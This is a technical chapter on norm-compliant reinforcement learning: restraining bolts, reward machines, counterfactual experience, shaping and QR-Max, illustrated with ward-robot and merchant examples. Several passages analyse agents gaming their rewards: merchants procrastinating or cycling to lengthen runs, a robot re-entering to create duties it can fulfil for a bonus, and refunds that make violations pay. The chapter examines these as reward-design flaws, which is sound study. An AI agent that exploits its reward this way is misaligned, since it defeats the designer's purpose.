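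### Restraining bolts

So far, one designer has described both the world and the norm. In practice, a hospital or regulator may write the norm, and a manufacturer may build the robot, which has its own sensors and description of its surroundings. De Giacomo and colleagues studied this arrangement in 2019, borrowing the term "restraining bolt" from Star Wars, where owners fit the device to a droid to limit what it does.

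A restraining bolt, in their definition, is a set of temporal formulas, each with a reward, over features of the world that the agent itself may not perceive. In their party example, the robot perceives its own position and the positions of the drinks, snacks and people. The bolt has access to each guest's identity, age and what they have received. It sends the robot only the extra rewards and the current state of each automaton. The robot applies an ordinary learning method to its own features plus those automaton states, without ever receiving the guests' ages. Scaling the bolt's rewards requires only the order of magnitude of the robot's own rewards.

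Nobody has to specify how the robot's description of the world relates to the bolt's, because the world itself connects them during training. The designer can therefore use one bolt on several robots, or change the bolt on a given robot.

The paper's main theorem is that an agent which learns on this reduced state finds an optimal policy. One step of the proof holds only under an assumption missing from the theorem. The full process, which includes the bolt's features, is an MDP. De Giacomo and colleagues then drop the bolt's current features from the transition probabilities. They justify this by the fact that the next automaton state follows from the current one and the next labels, but those labels may depend on features that the agent cannot perceive.

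Suppose the dispenser is empty all day on half of all days, and only the bolt can sense this. When the robot arrives with its duty pending, its first attempt to clean has an even chance of working. If that attempt fails, later ones will too, but the robot is still in "dispenser, duty pending". A policy based only on this pair of states can keep trying forever, never try, or give up at random. A robot that remembered its attempts would try once and, if that failed, call a nurse. The theorem therefore requires that the features only the bolt senses have no influence on the next step once the agent's own features and the automaton states are known. The original ward meets this condition because the place and the action determine the label there. Otherwise, the designer can add the missing feature to the robot's state, or add an automaton that records the failed attempt.

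De Giacomo and colleagues tested the method in simulation. They used n-step Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the rewards from the next several steps, 100 in this case. To speed up learning, the bolt gave part of each reward early, as the automaton progressed.

| Task | What the agent perceives | What only the bolt perceives | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks | positions of paddle and ball, direction of the ball | which bricks remain | clear the columns from left to right |
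| Sapientino, a children's game with a robot on a 5 × 7 grid | the robot's position and heading | colour of the current cell, whether the robot has just beeped | visit two (or all three) cells of each of seven colours, in a fixed order of colours |
| Cocktail party | positions of the robot, the items and the people | each guest's identity, age and items received | one drink and one snack for each guest, no alcohol for minors |

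In Breakout, De Giacomo and colleagues used the same restraining bolt on two agents. One could also shoot at the bricks and trained for five minutes on a wall of 4 × 6 bricks, while the other could only move the paddle and trained for an hour on 4 × 5. Both learned to follow the order, with different policies. In Sapientino, a robot that could move in any direction learned within three minutes to visit two cells per colour, reaching the full score of 14 cells. A robot that had to turn before driving learned within an hour to visit all three cells per colour, reaching the full score of 21. In the party task, which had two guests, the robot learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about a minute of simulation. They also tested the Sapientino agent in a Minecraft world with ten tasks and report that it learned several of them, but they don't include those results.

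The experiments support the claim that one bolt can work with different agents. They are weaker evidence about reliability, because the time limits for training were long enough that the agent always found a policy that met the rule. The tests therefore show roughly how long learning takes on small problems, but not how often it fails. Episodes also ended as soon as the agent could no longer satisfy the rule, so none of the agents had to learn to carry on after a breach, which a hospital robot would need to do. De Giacomo and colleagues say that they do not guarantee compliance during or after training, since a bolt may ask for something the agent is unable to do. Checking a finished policy formally would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's features, which the training does not use.

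### If the agent does not see the automaton state

None of those experiments gave the agent the bolt's rewards without the automaton states, but the ward example shows what would happen. Suppose the penalty for a dirty touch is still 5 but the robot sees only its place, so that, as before, it cannot both treat the patient and always keep the norm. With one fixed action for each place, its best policy is to go straight to the bed and touch the patient with a dirty gripper, incurring the penalty every time. This policy has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the penalty is above 10, the best policy is never to touch the patient.

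Choosing at random helps a little. If the robot at the dispenser cleans with probability 0.6 in each step and otherwise leaves for the bed, where it touches the patient, its policy has a value of about 5.4. But it breaks the norm in 40% of its runs by leaving before it cleans. With the automaton state, the value is 7.29 and the robot never breaks the norm. The penalty is the same in both cases, so a designer whose robot keeps breaking a norm despite the penalty should check what the robot can observe before raising the penalty.

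The robot can sometimes do without the automaton state if its observations carry the same information. A sensor that shows whether the gripper is wet with disinfectant would be enough, as long as the gripper doesn't dry before the robot reaches the bed. A full record of the robot's moves since it entered would also be enough, because in this small ward its moves determine the labels. At the party, such a record would not be enough, because the robot's moves alone don't reveal which guest is a minor.

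### Growth with several norms

Ten norms with three automaton states each are small as separate automata, but the product needs a separate state for each combination of their states, up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for every state of the world. The ward's three places would become up to 177,147 states. A robot that distinguishes 1,000 positions would need up to 59 million states, and a Q-learning table has an entry for every action in each of them.

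Usually the agent can reach only a fraction of these combinations. Suppose the ten norms all require a clean gripper, each before a different act, such as touching a patient, handling food or opening the medicine cabinet. *Entered* starts all ten duties and *cleaned* discharges them together, so the norms that the robot has not yet violated are either all pending or all not pending. Across every possible set of violated norms, that gives 2,047 reachable combinations. Under the maintenance reading, if the automata reset after a violation, each has two states and a breach leaves the duty pending. Only two of the 1,024 combinations can then occur. The designer can still attach a different penalty to each norm.

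Norms with separate triggers don't collapse like this. If ten patients can each raise an alarm that the robot must report before it leaves the ward, any subset of the alarms may be open at once, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Facts about the world may reduce this number. If at most two alarms are ever open at once, there are only 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 combinations.

An algorithm can exploit such limits without anyone working them out beforehand. The one by Bacchus and colleagues begins with the starting versions of the states, follows every possible action from them, and adds a new state only when an action leads to it. Its work in this stage is proportional to the number of states it produces. A learning program can do something similar by creating a table entry only when the agent first visits a pair, so it stores nothing for pairs that cannot occur.

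Brafman and colleagues recommend minimising each norm's automaton before planning or learning starts. This takes little effort because the formulas are typically much smaller than the agent's world, and any superfluous state enlarges the whole product. They also proved that if every automaton is minimal, their combination contains no two equivalent states, provided the rewards for the different norms stay separate. The designer can then add an eleventh norm by attaching one more automaton, without rebuilding the other ten. But minimising the automata does not remove combinations that the world rules out. For example, the ward automaton is already minimal, and three of its nine pairs are still unreachable.

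When many duties are independent, all their combinations remain, and the agent may encounter most of these combinations rarely or never during training. With a table, the agent cannot apply what it learned with one alarm open to the case where a second alarm is also open, which is one reason to give the automaton states to a neural network as inputs.

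## Rewarding compliance or punishing violation

So far, the designer has penalised the ward robot for touching a patient with a dirty gripper, but could instead reward it for keeping the norm. The two approaches can teach an agent very different behaviour, even though the violation formula is the negation of the compliance formula.

The original restraining bolts of De Giacomo and colleagues reward the agent when the trace so far satisfies the formula. That suits a goal such as serving every guest, because the formula becomes true only once the robot has served them all. But the compliance formula for a conditional norm, G(trigger → …), is true from the start and stays true as long as the trigger does not occur. Neufeld and colleagues (2024) prove that the formula's automaton is then in a final state at every step, so the agent collects the reward while the norm requires nothing of it.

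Suppose the ward robot receives a reward r for every step at which the compliance formula holds. The clean run takes four steps and is worth 7.29 + 3.44r. The dirty run earns r only for the move to the bed, so it is worth 9 + r. A robot that idles and never touches anybody receives r forever, which is worth 10r. The clean run beats the dirty run if r is above 0.70 and beats idling only if r is below 1.11.

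### The merchant example

In larger tasks there may be no suitable value at all. The 2024 paper shows this with a merchant on a small map that has a dangerous area, a rock and a tree. Extracting ore or wood earns 50, and each item the merchant unloads at the market earns 100. The norm forbids extracting wood, and the merchant receives r at every step that complies with G(at tree → ¬extract). It starts in the dangerous area, under attack, and has three policies worth comparing:

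- It obeys. It fights its way out, extracts ore two steps later and unloads it at the market at step ten: V₁ = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- It disobeys. It also extracts wood at step four and sells both items: V₂ = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- It stays where it is. It tries to escape, which never succeeds in this environment, until the damage ends the run after 15 attempts with a penalty of 50: V₃ = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

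Obeying is better than disobeying if V₁ − V₂ is positive:

rγ⁴ − 50γ⁴ − 100γ¹⁰ > 0, so r > 50 + 100γ⁶

With γ = 0.9, r must exceed 103.14. Obeying is better than staying if V₁ − V₃ is positive:

50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ > r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴)

The left side is 85.66 and the right side is 1.428r, so r must be below 59.99. No r meets both conditions. A reward large enough to protect the trees makes the merchant stay with the bandits, because staying earns it five more rewards. Neufeld and colleagues saw the same thing in their experiments, where agents moved in cycles to lengthen their runs.

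A lower discount factor would open a gap between the bounds. At γ = 0.8, for example, any r between about 76 and 123 works. Neufeld and colleagues reply that γ may already be tuned to the agent's main task. Lowering it also makes the agent more short-sighted, since a reward ten steps away would count for 11% of its value instead of 35%.

The example also assumes, in V₂, that the merchant loses r for only one step when it extracts wood. But "always" can't become true again once the merchant has broken it. Unless something resets the automaton, the merchant loses r at every step from the fourth to the last, which is 3.07r in total instead of 0.66r. The lower bound then drops from 103.14 to 22.01, and any r between 22.01 and 59.99 works on this map. The upper bound doesn't change, so the merchant is tempted to delay in either case. But the proof that no reward works applies only to a bolt under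 which the merchant loses r for one step per violation.

With that forgiveness, rewarding compliance gives the merchant r at every step except when it violates the norm. This is the same as a fixed reward of r per step and a penalty of r per violation. If all runs had the same length, the fixed reward would not change which behavior is best. Here the runs last ten or fifteen steps, so the fixed reward favors the longer ones. If the designer keeps the penalty and drops the fixed reward, obeying is worth 75.37, disobeying 143.04 − 0.66r, and staying −10.29. Obeying is then best for every r above 103.14, with no upper limit.

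Another idea is to reward the agent only when it fulfils a duty. In the ward, the robot would earn b each time it cleans with a duty pending. But it could then go back to the door, re-enter and clean again, creating new duties just to fulfil them.

| Scheme | Clean run | Dirty run | Never treating anybody | Values that work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward r for each compliant step | 7.29 + 3.44r | 9 + r | 10r | 0.70 to 1.11 |
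| Reward b for each fulfilled duty | 7.29 + 0.9b | 9 | 3.32b | 1.9 to 3.01 |
| Penalty w for each violation | 7.29 | 9 − 0.9w | 0 | anything above 1.9 |

Some methods still reward compliance. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) point to a 2024 deep-learning method by Xiao, Li and Wang that rewards an agent for satisfying a temporal formula and can therefore lead to the same procrastination.

### Normative restraining bolts

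The 2024 paper's alternative is the normative restraining bolt, a labelling function together with a list of violation formulas, each with a negative reward:

⟨L, {(ψ₁, −r₁), …, (ψₙ, −rₙ)}⟩, with every rᵢ above 0

At each step, the agent receives its own reward minus rᵢ for every norm i whose automaton moves into its final state.

Neufeld and colleagues trace the idea to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 proposed reducing statements about duty to statements about necessity. In his scheme, "p is obligatory" means that, necessarily, if p is not the case, a sanction follows:

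O p = □(¬p → sanction)

This also avoids the problem that no temporal formula can be an obligation, because the formula only describes the violation and the sanction is added separately. But Anderson's sanction has no size, whereas a learning agent weighs a bolt's penalty against the other rewards it could get. The agent will therefore violate the norm if it stands to gain enough.

Because the automaton resets after each violation, later violations bring further penalties. Without the reset, the merchant would receive the negative reward rᵢ at every step after its first violation, which would give it a reason to end the run early.

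The reset to the start state, which applies to at-once and achievement duties, can leave violations unpenalized when the deadline of one duty also triggers the next. For example, a bookkeeping agent might have to file a report between each month's end and the following one. If it misses a report, the automaton returns to its start state and that month's end does not trigger a new duty, so no report is required for the next month. An agent that never files is therefore penalized only every second month. The designer can avoid this by having the automaton go to "duty pending" instead.

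Permissions enter the bolt as exceptions. If the bolt forbids α in situation β₁, and an agent may nevertheless do α when β₂ also holds, the designer adds a second formula with a reward of the same size:

(F(α ∧ β₁), −r) and (F(α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂), +r)

When both formulas become true, the reward cancels the penalty. In the ward, the exception for emergencies would be F(entered ∧ (¬cleaned U (touched ∧ emergency))) with a reward of w.

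This keeps the norm and its exceptions separate, but the amounts must match, so a designer who raises the penalty must also raise the refund. Overlapping exceptions are more dangerous. Suppose the robot may also touch a patient with a dirty gripper on a doctor's order, and the designer adds a second refund for this. In an emergency with a doctor's order, the robot receives a penalty of w and refunds totalling 2w, so it earns a net reward of w for the dirty touch. Joining the two conditions with "or" in one formula prevents this.

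The resets of the norm and exception automata have to match as well. In the 2024 paper, exception automata return to their start state, which suits the at-once prohibitions they accompany. Under its maintenance reading, however, the ward norm stays pending after a dirty touch. A robot that touches a patient twice in an emergency would then be penalized twice but have only one penalty cancelled, unless the designer makes the exception's automaton stay pending too.

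### The three case studies

Neufeld and colleagues tested the bolts on a larger merchant map. Without norms, the merchant learned to take the route with the most resources and to fight in the dangerous areas. They then trained it for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms.

| Set of norms | Norms | Rewards and penalties | Learned behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacifist | stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, give up the goods | −5; −120 | gives up its goods in the area it has to cross and goes around the next |
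| Environmentally friendly | do not extract wood; extracting is permitted while carrying none | −100; +100 | extracts wood exactly once |
| Early | after being at home, reach the market before sundown | −50 | takes a shorter, less profitable route and arrives in time |

The three sets cover a back-up duty, an exception and a deadline. The paper shows one learned route for each set, which shows that a bolt can produce the intended behaviour but is little evidence of how often training succeeds. Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error. Their 2025 paper has an algorithm that computes the smallest sufficient penalties, which are 2.9 and 67.7 for the pacifist norms and 88.1 for the wood.

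In the pacifist case, they also set up the environment so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market, which it could reach only through a dangerous area. Their 2025 paper describes how, with only the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circles near its home until the episode runs out of time. Punishing violations removes the reward for delay, but if the task requires breaking a norm, an agent that keeps the norm still loses the least reward by delaying. Whether the merchant should then stay at home depends on how much the norm matters, which the designer has to decide.

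### Feedback that comes too rarely

An agent can learn from penalties what to avoid, but they give it little help in finding a behaviour that both completes the task and follows the norms. If the only positive reward comes at the end of a long sequence of correct actions, an agent that explores at random may never receive it, a problem known as sparse rewards.

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) ran experiments on the trade-off between sparse and frequent feedback in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*. They describe norms through institutions, such as "store", which define roles, actions and objects. A designer then connects those roles, actions and objects to a particular robot and place. Their simulated robot, Robby, has to buy a pack of batteries by picking it up and then paying at the cash register.

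At each point in a run, a norm is fulfilled, violated or neutral. "Pick up before paying" is neutral until Robby either picks up or pays, so Robby earns no reward from it by standing still. A compliance formula has no neutral value, because it counts a norm that is not in force as satisfied.

The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode when all norms are fulfilled. Each step carries a penalty of 0.0001, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. Robby learned the whole sequence from this reward alone when the store had three items, but with 13 items only one of ten training trials succeeded.

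The alternative is to reward Robby whenever it fulfils a single norm. This gives feedback much earlier but can trap the learner in a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves even though a better one exists. In a later version of the task, Robby also had to leave through the door, after paying. That made five norms, worth 0.2 each. A robot that pays first and picks up the batteries afterwards breaks one norm about order but can still fulfil the other four and earn 0.8 out of 1, which leaves it little incentive to explore further.

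Tomic and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. One stops all further rewards after the first violation, so the robot that pays first gets at most 0.2. The other ends the episode immediately and deducts the penalties for the steps the robot would otherwise have taken, so it can't avoid them by breaking a norm early. In both versions, full adherence still earns an extra reward of 1.

Both versions improved learning steadily on the five-norm task, although some trials were still not close to the best behaviour after four million steps. Ending the episode worked slightly better. The gain is probably real, because this task had more norms than the one on which the single reward had failed. However, Tomic and colleagues did not run the plain norm-by-norm scheme, so the local optimum has been argued for but not measured.

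The amount of information the robot received mattered at least as much as the reward. When it observed only the objects the norms concern, its input shrank from 162 numbers to 39, and almost all trials on the 13-item task succeeded with the single reward.

Stopping or restarting a run after a violation teaches an agent the order of events well, but it removes the part of the run in which a back-up duty would apply. A robot whose episode ends when it walks out without paying never learns to go back and pay. The resets of the normative restraining bolt are better suited to norms with back-up duties. Reward machines can also supply intermediate rewards automatically through reward shaping.

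### Graded rewards

In their November 2025 paper, Adalat and Belardinelli make feedback more frequent by letting a formula be partly true. Each label has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. The value of "not a" is 1 minus the value of a. "a and b" takes the smaller of the two values, and "a or b" takes the larger. "Always a" takes the lowest value of a over the run, and "eventually a" takes the highest.

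A program translates the formula into a monitor, a finite-state machine with registers that store numbers, such as the lowest value so far. At every step, the monitor outputs the formula's current degree of truth multiplied by a weight.

One test is the cart-pole task, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole on it. The label *balanced* is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at a tilt of 0.209 radians. The formula G balanced has weight 4. At a tilt of 0.05 the label is 0.76, so the monitor outputs 3.04. If the pole then tilts to 0.1, the label drops to 0.52 and the output to 2.09. The output stays at 2.09 even if the agent straightens the pole, because the register keeps the minimum. A true-or-false monitor would output 4 in all these cases, so the agent would not learn that it was getting closer to a fall.

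The number of monitor states grows only linearly with the length of the formula, whereas an ordinary automaton can grow doubly exponentially. The monitor needs fewer states because it stores the memory in registers instead. Adalat and Belardinelli define the agent's state as a pair of world state and monitor state, but two runs can reach the same pair with different register values and receive different rewards from then on. Their theorem that a policy based on this pair is enough therefore holds only if the agent also observes the registers, just as the ward robot has to observe its automaton state.

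Their method does not reset after a violation. Once the agent breaks a safety formula, roughly one that forbids something from ever happening, it receives the same fixed reward, zero or below, for the rest of the run. They give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light and should not be able to make up for it later. All three compliance formulas for norms are safety formulas, so a robot that had touched one patient with a dirty gripper would lose no further reward by touching others.

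Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors, true-or-false monitors and the reward that came with each environment (with an added goal position in cart-pole) on twelve standard tasks. They measured how much of the task the agent had completed at the end of each episode, averaged over training. A selection shows the range:

| Task | Hand-made reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
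| Acrobot (swing a two-part pendulum up to a height) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Mountain Car (build up speed to climb a hill) | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi (collect a passenger and drop them off) | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid without falling into a hole) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Island Navigation (reach a goal without entering the water) | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

The graded monitor did better than the true-or-false monitor on every task but Frozen Lake, eleven of the twelve, though often by only a point or two. The hand-made reward was best on nine. The large gain on Acrobot may not be due to grading alone, because the graded version also rewarded speed and gave the goal a weight of 50 instead of 10. On the small grids, a graded distance to the goal ignored obstacles and drew agents into unproductive areas, so Adalat and Belardinelli mostly kept true-or-false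 labels there.

The weak result on Island Navigation may be another case of the merchant's problem. The specification gives 100 for "always out of the water" and 50 for "eventually at the goal", and takes off 1 per step. Since "always out of the water" is true at every step until the agent gets wet, an agent that stays on dry land gets 99 per step. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent gives up 99 per step for a single reward of 50. With both monitors, the agent settled on worse policies than it did with the hand-made reward, which fits this explanation, although other causes are possible.

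None of the twelve tasks has a norm with a trigger and a deadline. Grading would change nothing for the current ward norm, because *entered*, *cleaned* and *touched* are all yes-or-no labels, and the smallest or largest of their values is always 0 or 1. Grading could help if a sensor reported how clean the gripper was. The designer would then have to decide whether touching a patient with a gripper that is 90% clean is a small violation or a full one.

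## Training the agent

Once each norm has a machine and each violation has a penalty, ordinary Q-learning can train the agent on the product. The update is the same as before, with a pair of world state and machine state in place of the world state alone:

Q(⟨s, u⟩, a) ← Q(⟨s, u⟩, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(⟨s′, u′⟩, a′) − Q(⟨s, u⟩, a) )

Toro Icarte and colleagues use this method as the baseline for several faster ones. It converges to an optimal policy for the product under the usual condition that the agent keeps trying every action in every pair.

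### One update for the ward robot

This example uses the two-state ward machine with a penalty weight of 5, a learning rate of 0.5 and a table that starts at zero. The robot touches the patient at the bed while its duty is pending. The reward is 10 − 5 = 5 and the episode ends, so the new entry is 0 + 0.5 × (5 − 0) = 2.5. Further dirty touches raise it to 3.75, then 4.38, and so on towards 5. Clean touches update a separate entry, which approaches 10.

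Each run passes these values back only one step. The first clean run changes only the entry for the clean touch. The second also changes the entry for going from the dispenser to the bed, the third also changes the entry for cleaning, and the fourth also changes the entry for going from the door to the dispenser. The dirty run has only two actions, so its value reaches the door after two runs. The robot therefore tends to learn the dirty route first.

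Suppose the robot already values going straight to the bed at 4.5, the true value of the dirty run. The clean run is worth 7.29, but the robot's estimate of it at the door starts at zero and passes 4.5 only on the eighth clean run. If the robot picks a random action one time in ten, it sets out for the dispenser in about one episode in twenty, so eight clean runs can easily take 160 episodes. Until then it breaks the norm in nearly every episode. A graph of its reward would show a long flat stretch near 5 and then a climb to 10. Someone who stopped training on the flat stretch might conclude that the penalty was too small, although any penalty above 1.9 makes the clean run worth more than the dirty one.

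### Replaying each step from every machine state

Plain Q-learning ignores something the designer knows, namely how the machine works. Suppose the robot takes action a in place s and arrives in s′, and the labels for that step are σ. For every machine state ū, the designer can work out what would have happened if the machine had been in ū:

next machine state = δᵤ(ū, σ), reward = r(s, a) + δᵣ(ū, σ)

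Toro Icarte and colleagues train the learner on all of these experiences, one for each machine state, and call them counterfactual experiences. When the ward robot touches the patient with a clean gripper, it also receives the experience of a dirty touch, with a reward of 5, so it can learn the value of a dirty touch without making one. Likewise, a robot that has made many dirty runs has already learned the value of a clean touch. In the calculation above, this moves the turning point from the eighth clean run to the sixth.

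The method does not change the optimal policy. The world moves from s to s′ with the same probability regardless of the machine's state, so each invented experience occurs as often as a real one would. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning therefore applies unchanged.

Replaying experience this way relies on the robot's state containing everything that affects the next step. Suppose nurses sometimes stop a robot when they notice its gripper is dirty, but the robot's state doesn't include whether the gripper is dirty. Replaying a clean touch as a dirty one would teach the robot that dirty touches always succeed.

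The learner must also be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. Q-learning is off-policy, but some popular deep reinforcement learning methods are not. Finally, each real step requires one update per machine state. Ten independent duties with two states each would require 1,024 updates per step, although a designer can leave out combinations of states that never occur.

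### Learning an option for each transition

Another method breaks the problem into options. An option is a small policy for reaching one sub-goal, with conditions for starting and stopping it. Toro Icarte and colleagues create one option for each pair of machine states that a transition connects. The option receives the usual reward, plus a bonus if the machine moves to the intended state. The designer can also add a penalty if it moves to another state. The option stops when the machine changes state. A higher-level policy learns which option to start, and all the options learn at once from counterfactual experiences.

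This often speeds up learning but can lead to a worse policy, because each option is trained to finish as soon as possible, whatever comes next. Suppose the ward has two dispensers, one a single step from the door and four steps from the bed, the other two steps from the door and one from the bed. If the robot uses the first, it touches the patient on its seventh action, which is worth 5.31. If it uses the second, it touches the patient on its fifth, which is worth 6.56. The option for discharging the duty always goes to the first dispenser because it gets its bonus sooner there. The higher-level policy can't correct this, since both dispensers belong to the same transition.

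Norms also call for different options than tasks do. Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the options for staying in the same machine state, because no optimal policy in their tasks needed them. The ward machine tracks a duty rather than progress on the task, so the robot treats the patient while the machine stays in "no duty pending". Without the option for staying there, the robot would have no option for doing its job. The three-state ward automaton would add a harmful option. The option for its transition from "duty pending" to "violated" would learn to touch patients with a dirty gripper as fast as possible. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues omitted options that lead to bad endings.

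### Shaping the reward

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide the learner. Most additions change which policy is best, as the cleaning bonus did when it kept the robot at the dispenser for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of addition is safe. It assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

r′ = r + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step of a run adds the discounted potential of the next state, and the following step subtracts the same amount. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. This changes the total discounted reward of every run from s₀ by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

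Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential by treating the reward machine as a small decision process in which the agent may choose the labels. They find the best value v(u) of each machine state and set Φ to −v(u). In one of their tasks, an agent earns 1 for taking coffee to an office without stepping on any decoration. With γ at 0.9, v is 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1 afterward. Shaping adds 0.09 to the reward for each step without the coffee and 0.1 for each step with it. An agent that wanders forever without fetching coffee collects a discounted total of 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same amount that an agent receives for stepping on a decoration immediately.

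This calculation adds nothing for the ward machine, because the machine outputs only penalties and the best labels avoid them, so v is zero in both states. The designer can set the potential by hand, say to −2 while the duty is pending and 0 otherwise. Each step with the duty pending then adds 0.2, cleaning adds 2, and re-entering with a clean gripper subtracts 1.8. A robot that cleans, leaves, re-enters and cleans again gains nothing extra, because every run that starts at the door gains exactly 2 from the shaping. The robot still gets an immediate signal for cleaning, two steps before it earns the reward for the touch.

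However, a dirty touch also earns 2 from the shaping, because the potential rises from −2 to 0 when the episode ends. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the same effect in the coffee task, where stepping on a decoration earns an immediate shaping reward. They can't remove it, because the proof requires the same potential for good and bad endings.

### The four test environments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the three methods in two grid worlds and two continuous environments.

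In the office grid, the agent fetches coffee and mail and patrols rooms without breaking decorations. Over 60 independent trials with four tasks in rotation, counterfactual experience quickly reached optimal behaviour on every task and clearly outperformed plain Q-learning. The hierarchical method learned faster at first but ended with worse policies. The craft grid, modelled on Minecraft, has ten tasks, such as gathering iron and wood and then using a factory to build a bridge. Rewards are rarer there, and the advantage over plain Q-learning was much larger. In these grids, shaping helped both plain Q-learning and counterfactual experience, but not the hierarchical method.

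In the water environment, the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. Positions and speeds are continuous, so a neural network replaces the table. Over ten maps with two trials each, counterfactual experience again gave the best final policies. Shaping made every method worse when the agent trained on all ten tasks.

The half-cheetah is a simulated running robot with six joints. In the first task, it had to run back and forth between two points, with 1,000 steps per episode and 20 runs per method. Agents trained with counterfactual experience completed about nine laps. Hierarchical agents completed about six, because their options ran at full speed into each turning point and overshot. The baseline was no better than random after 30 million steps. The second task, designed to suit the hierarchical method, was to reach a distant point past four intermediate ones. The hierarchical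 agent arrived in under 90 steps. The agent trained with counterfactual experience sometimes arrived in 120 steps but was unreliable, because replaying a step from another machine state rarely produced a reward that the real step had missed.

The faster methods need fewer steps in the world but usually more computation. Average training times were:

| Environment | Baseline on the product | Counterfactual experience | Hierarchical method |
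| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Craft, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Half-cheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

For norms, counterfactual experience looks like the best default of the three. It keeps the optimal policy and lets the agent learn about violations from steps where it complied. But the tasks in these tests reward progress through a sequence, and violating any of their prohibitions, such as the one against breaking decorations, ends the episode. None of the tasks has a duty that the agent can violate and then continue the episode.

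Later researchers mostly extended the machines themselves. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) surveys machines that an agent infers from its own experience, machines that call other machines, machines that handle numbers, and machines whose transitions are random. Its example of random transitions is a coffee machine that malfunctions 10% of the time, so fetching coffee doesn't always move the task forward. A dispenser that is sometimes empty could be modelled the same way. Inferring a machine matters less for norms, since someone has usually written the norm down already.

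### Learning the world only once

Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it does not estimate how the environment works. A model-based method estimates the transition probabilities and then plans with them. R-Max, a well-known example, treats any action it has not tried often enough as if it brought the highest possible reward, so the agent seeks out unfamiliar actions until it has tried each one a set number of times.

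R-Max does a lot of unnecessary work on the product, because it learns where the corridor leads when the duty is pending and then learns it again when no duty is pending. In December 2025, Trapasso and colleagues published QR-Max, which keeps two separate sets of counts. One records how often the agent has tried each action in each world state, and the other records how often the machine has read each world state while in each machine state. The agent can then use the same estimates of the world in every machine state. If the machine is deterministic, the agent needs to observe each machine transition only once.

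Suppose a robot distinguishes 1,000 positions, has six actions and is subject to ten independent duties, which gives 1,024 combinations of pending duties. Trapasso and colleagues chose a threshold of 39 tries per action by experiment. With that threshold, R-Max on the product needs up to 240 million tries to learn about every action in every combination of position and pending duties. QR-Max needs 234,000 tries to learn the world and about a million to learn the machine. A variant that has the machine's transition table from the start can skip the tries for the machine. In both cases, planning still covers every pair of position and duty combination, so QR-Max reduces the experience needed but not the memory.

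QR-Max also guarantees, with a chosen high probability, that the agent's policy is more than a chosen margin below optimal on only a limited number of steps. The limit grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but in practice it is very loose. For the ward, with 39 tries per action, a margin of 0.1 and 95% probability, the formula gives roughly 400 million steps, before a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem also assumes that no reward is negative, so as stated it doesn't cover penalties. Widening the range of rewards to include them would probably only enlarge the limit.

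The tests were much more favourable. Trapasso and colleagues used three grid maps with random action outcomes and ran each method ten times. They stopped training when a statistical test on 10,000 episodes per policy could no longer distinguish the learned policy from the optimal one. The average numbers of steps were:

| Map | QR-Max | QR-Max, machine given | R-Max on the product | Counterfactual Q-learning, machine given |
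| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 × 10, letter and coffee delivery | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| 12 × 9 office, −100 for touching ornaments | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| 15 × 15 maze with two coffee machines | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

Trapasso and colleagues claim an improvement of one to two orders of magnitude. Compared with R-Max, the improvement is 3 to 11 times for the basic version and 12 to 87 times when the method has the reward machine from the start. In the maze, using the nearer coffee machine earns a reward of 1 and using the farther one earns 1,000, yet counterfactual Q-learning spent millions of steps on the nearer one. As with the dirty route in the ward, the agent finds an adequate behaviour early and rarely explores beyond it.

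The results above are for worlds with at most 225 cells. For continuous states, Trapasso and colleagues group similar states into buckets and treat each bucket as one state. On continuous versions of two small grid worlds, this method reached near-optimal performance in about 50 episodes, while a neural network needed more than 500. Bucketing has not been tested on inputs like camera images.

### Neural networks and the machine state

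Most larger problems need a neural network that takes a description of the state as input and outputs an estimated value for each action. To train it on the product, the designer appends the machine state to the input. For ten norms with two machine states each, this adds ten numbers, each 1 if the duty is pending and 0 if not, whereas a table would need 1,024 copies of every position. Unlike a table, the network may also generalise from one combination of duties to another, though not necessarily correctly. Q-learning with a neural network has no general guarantee of convergence.

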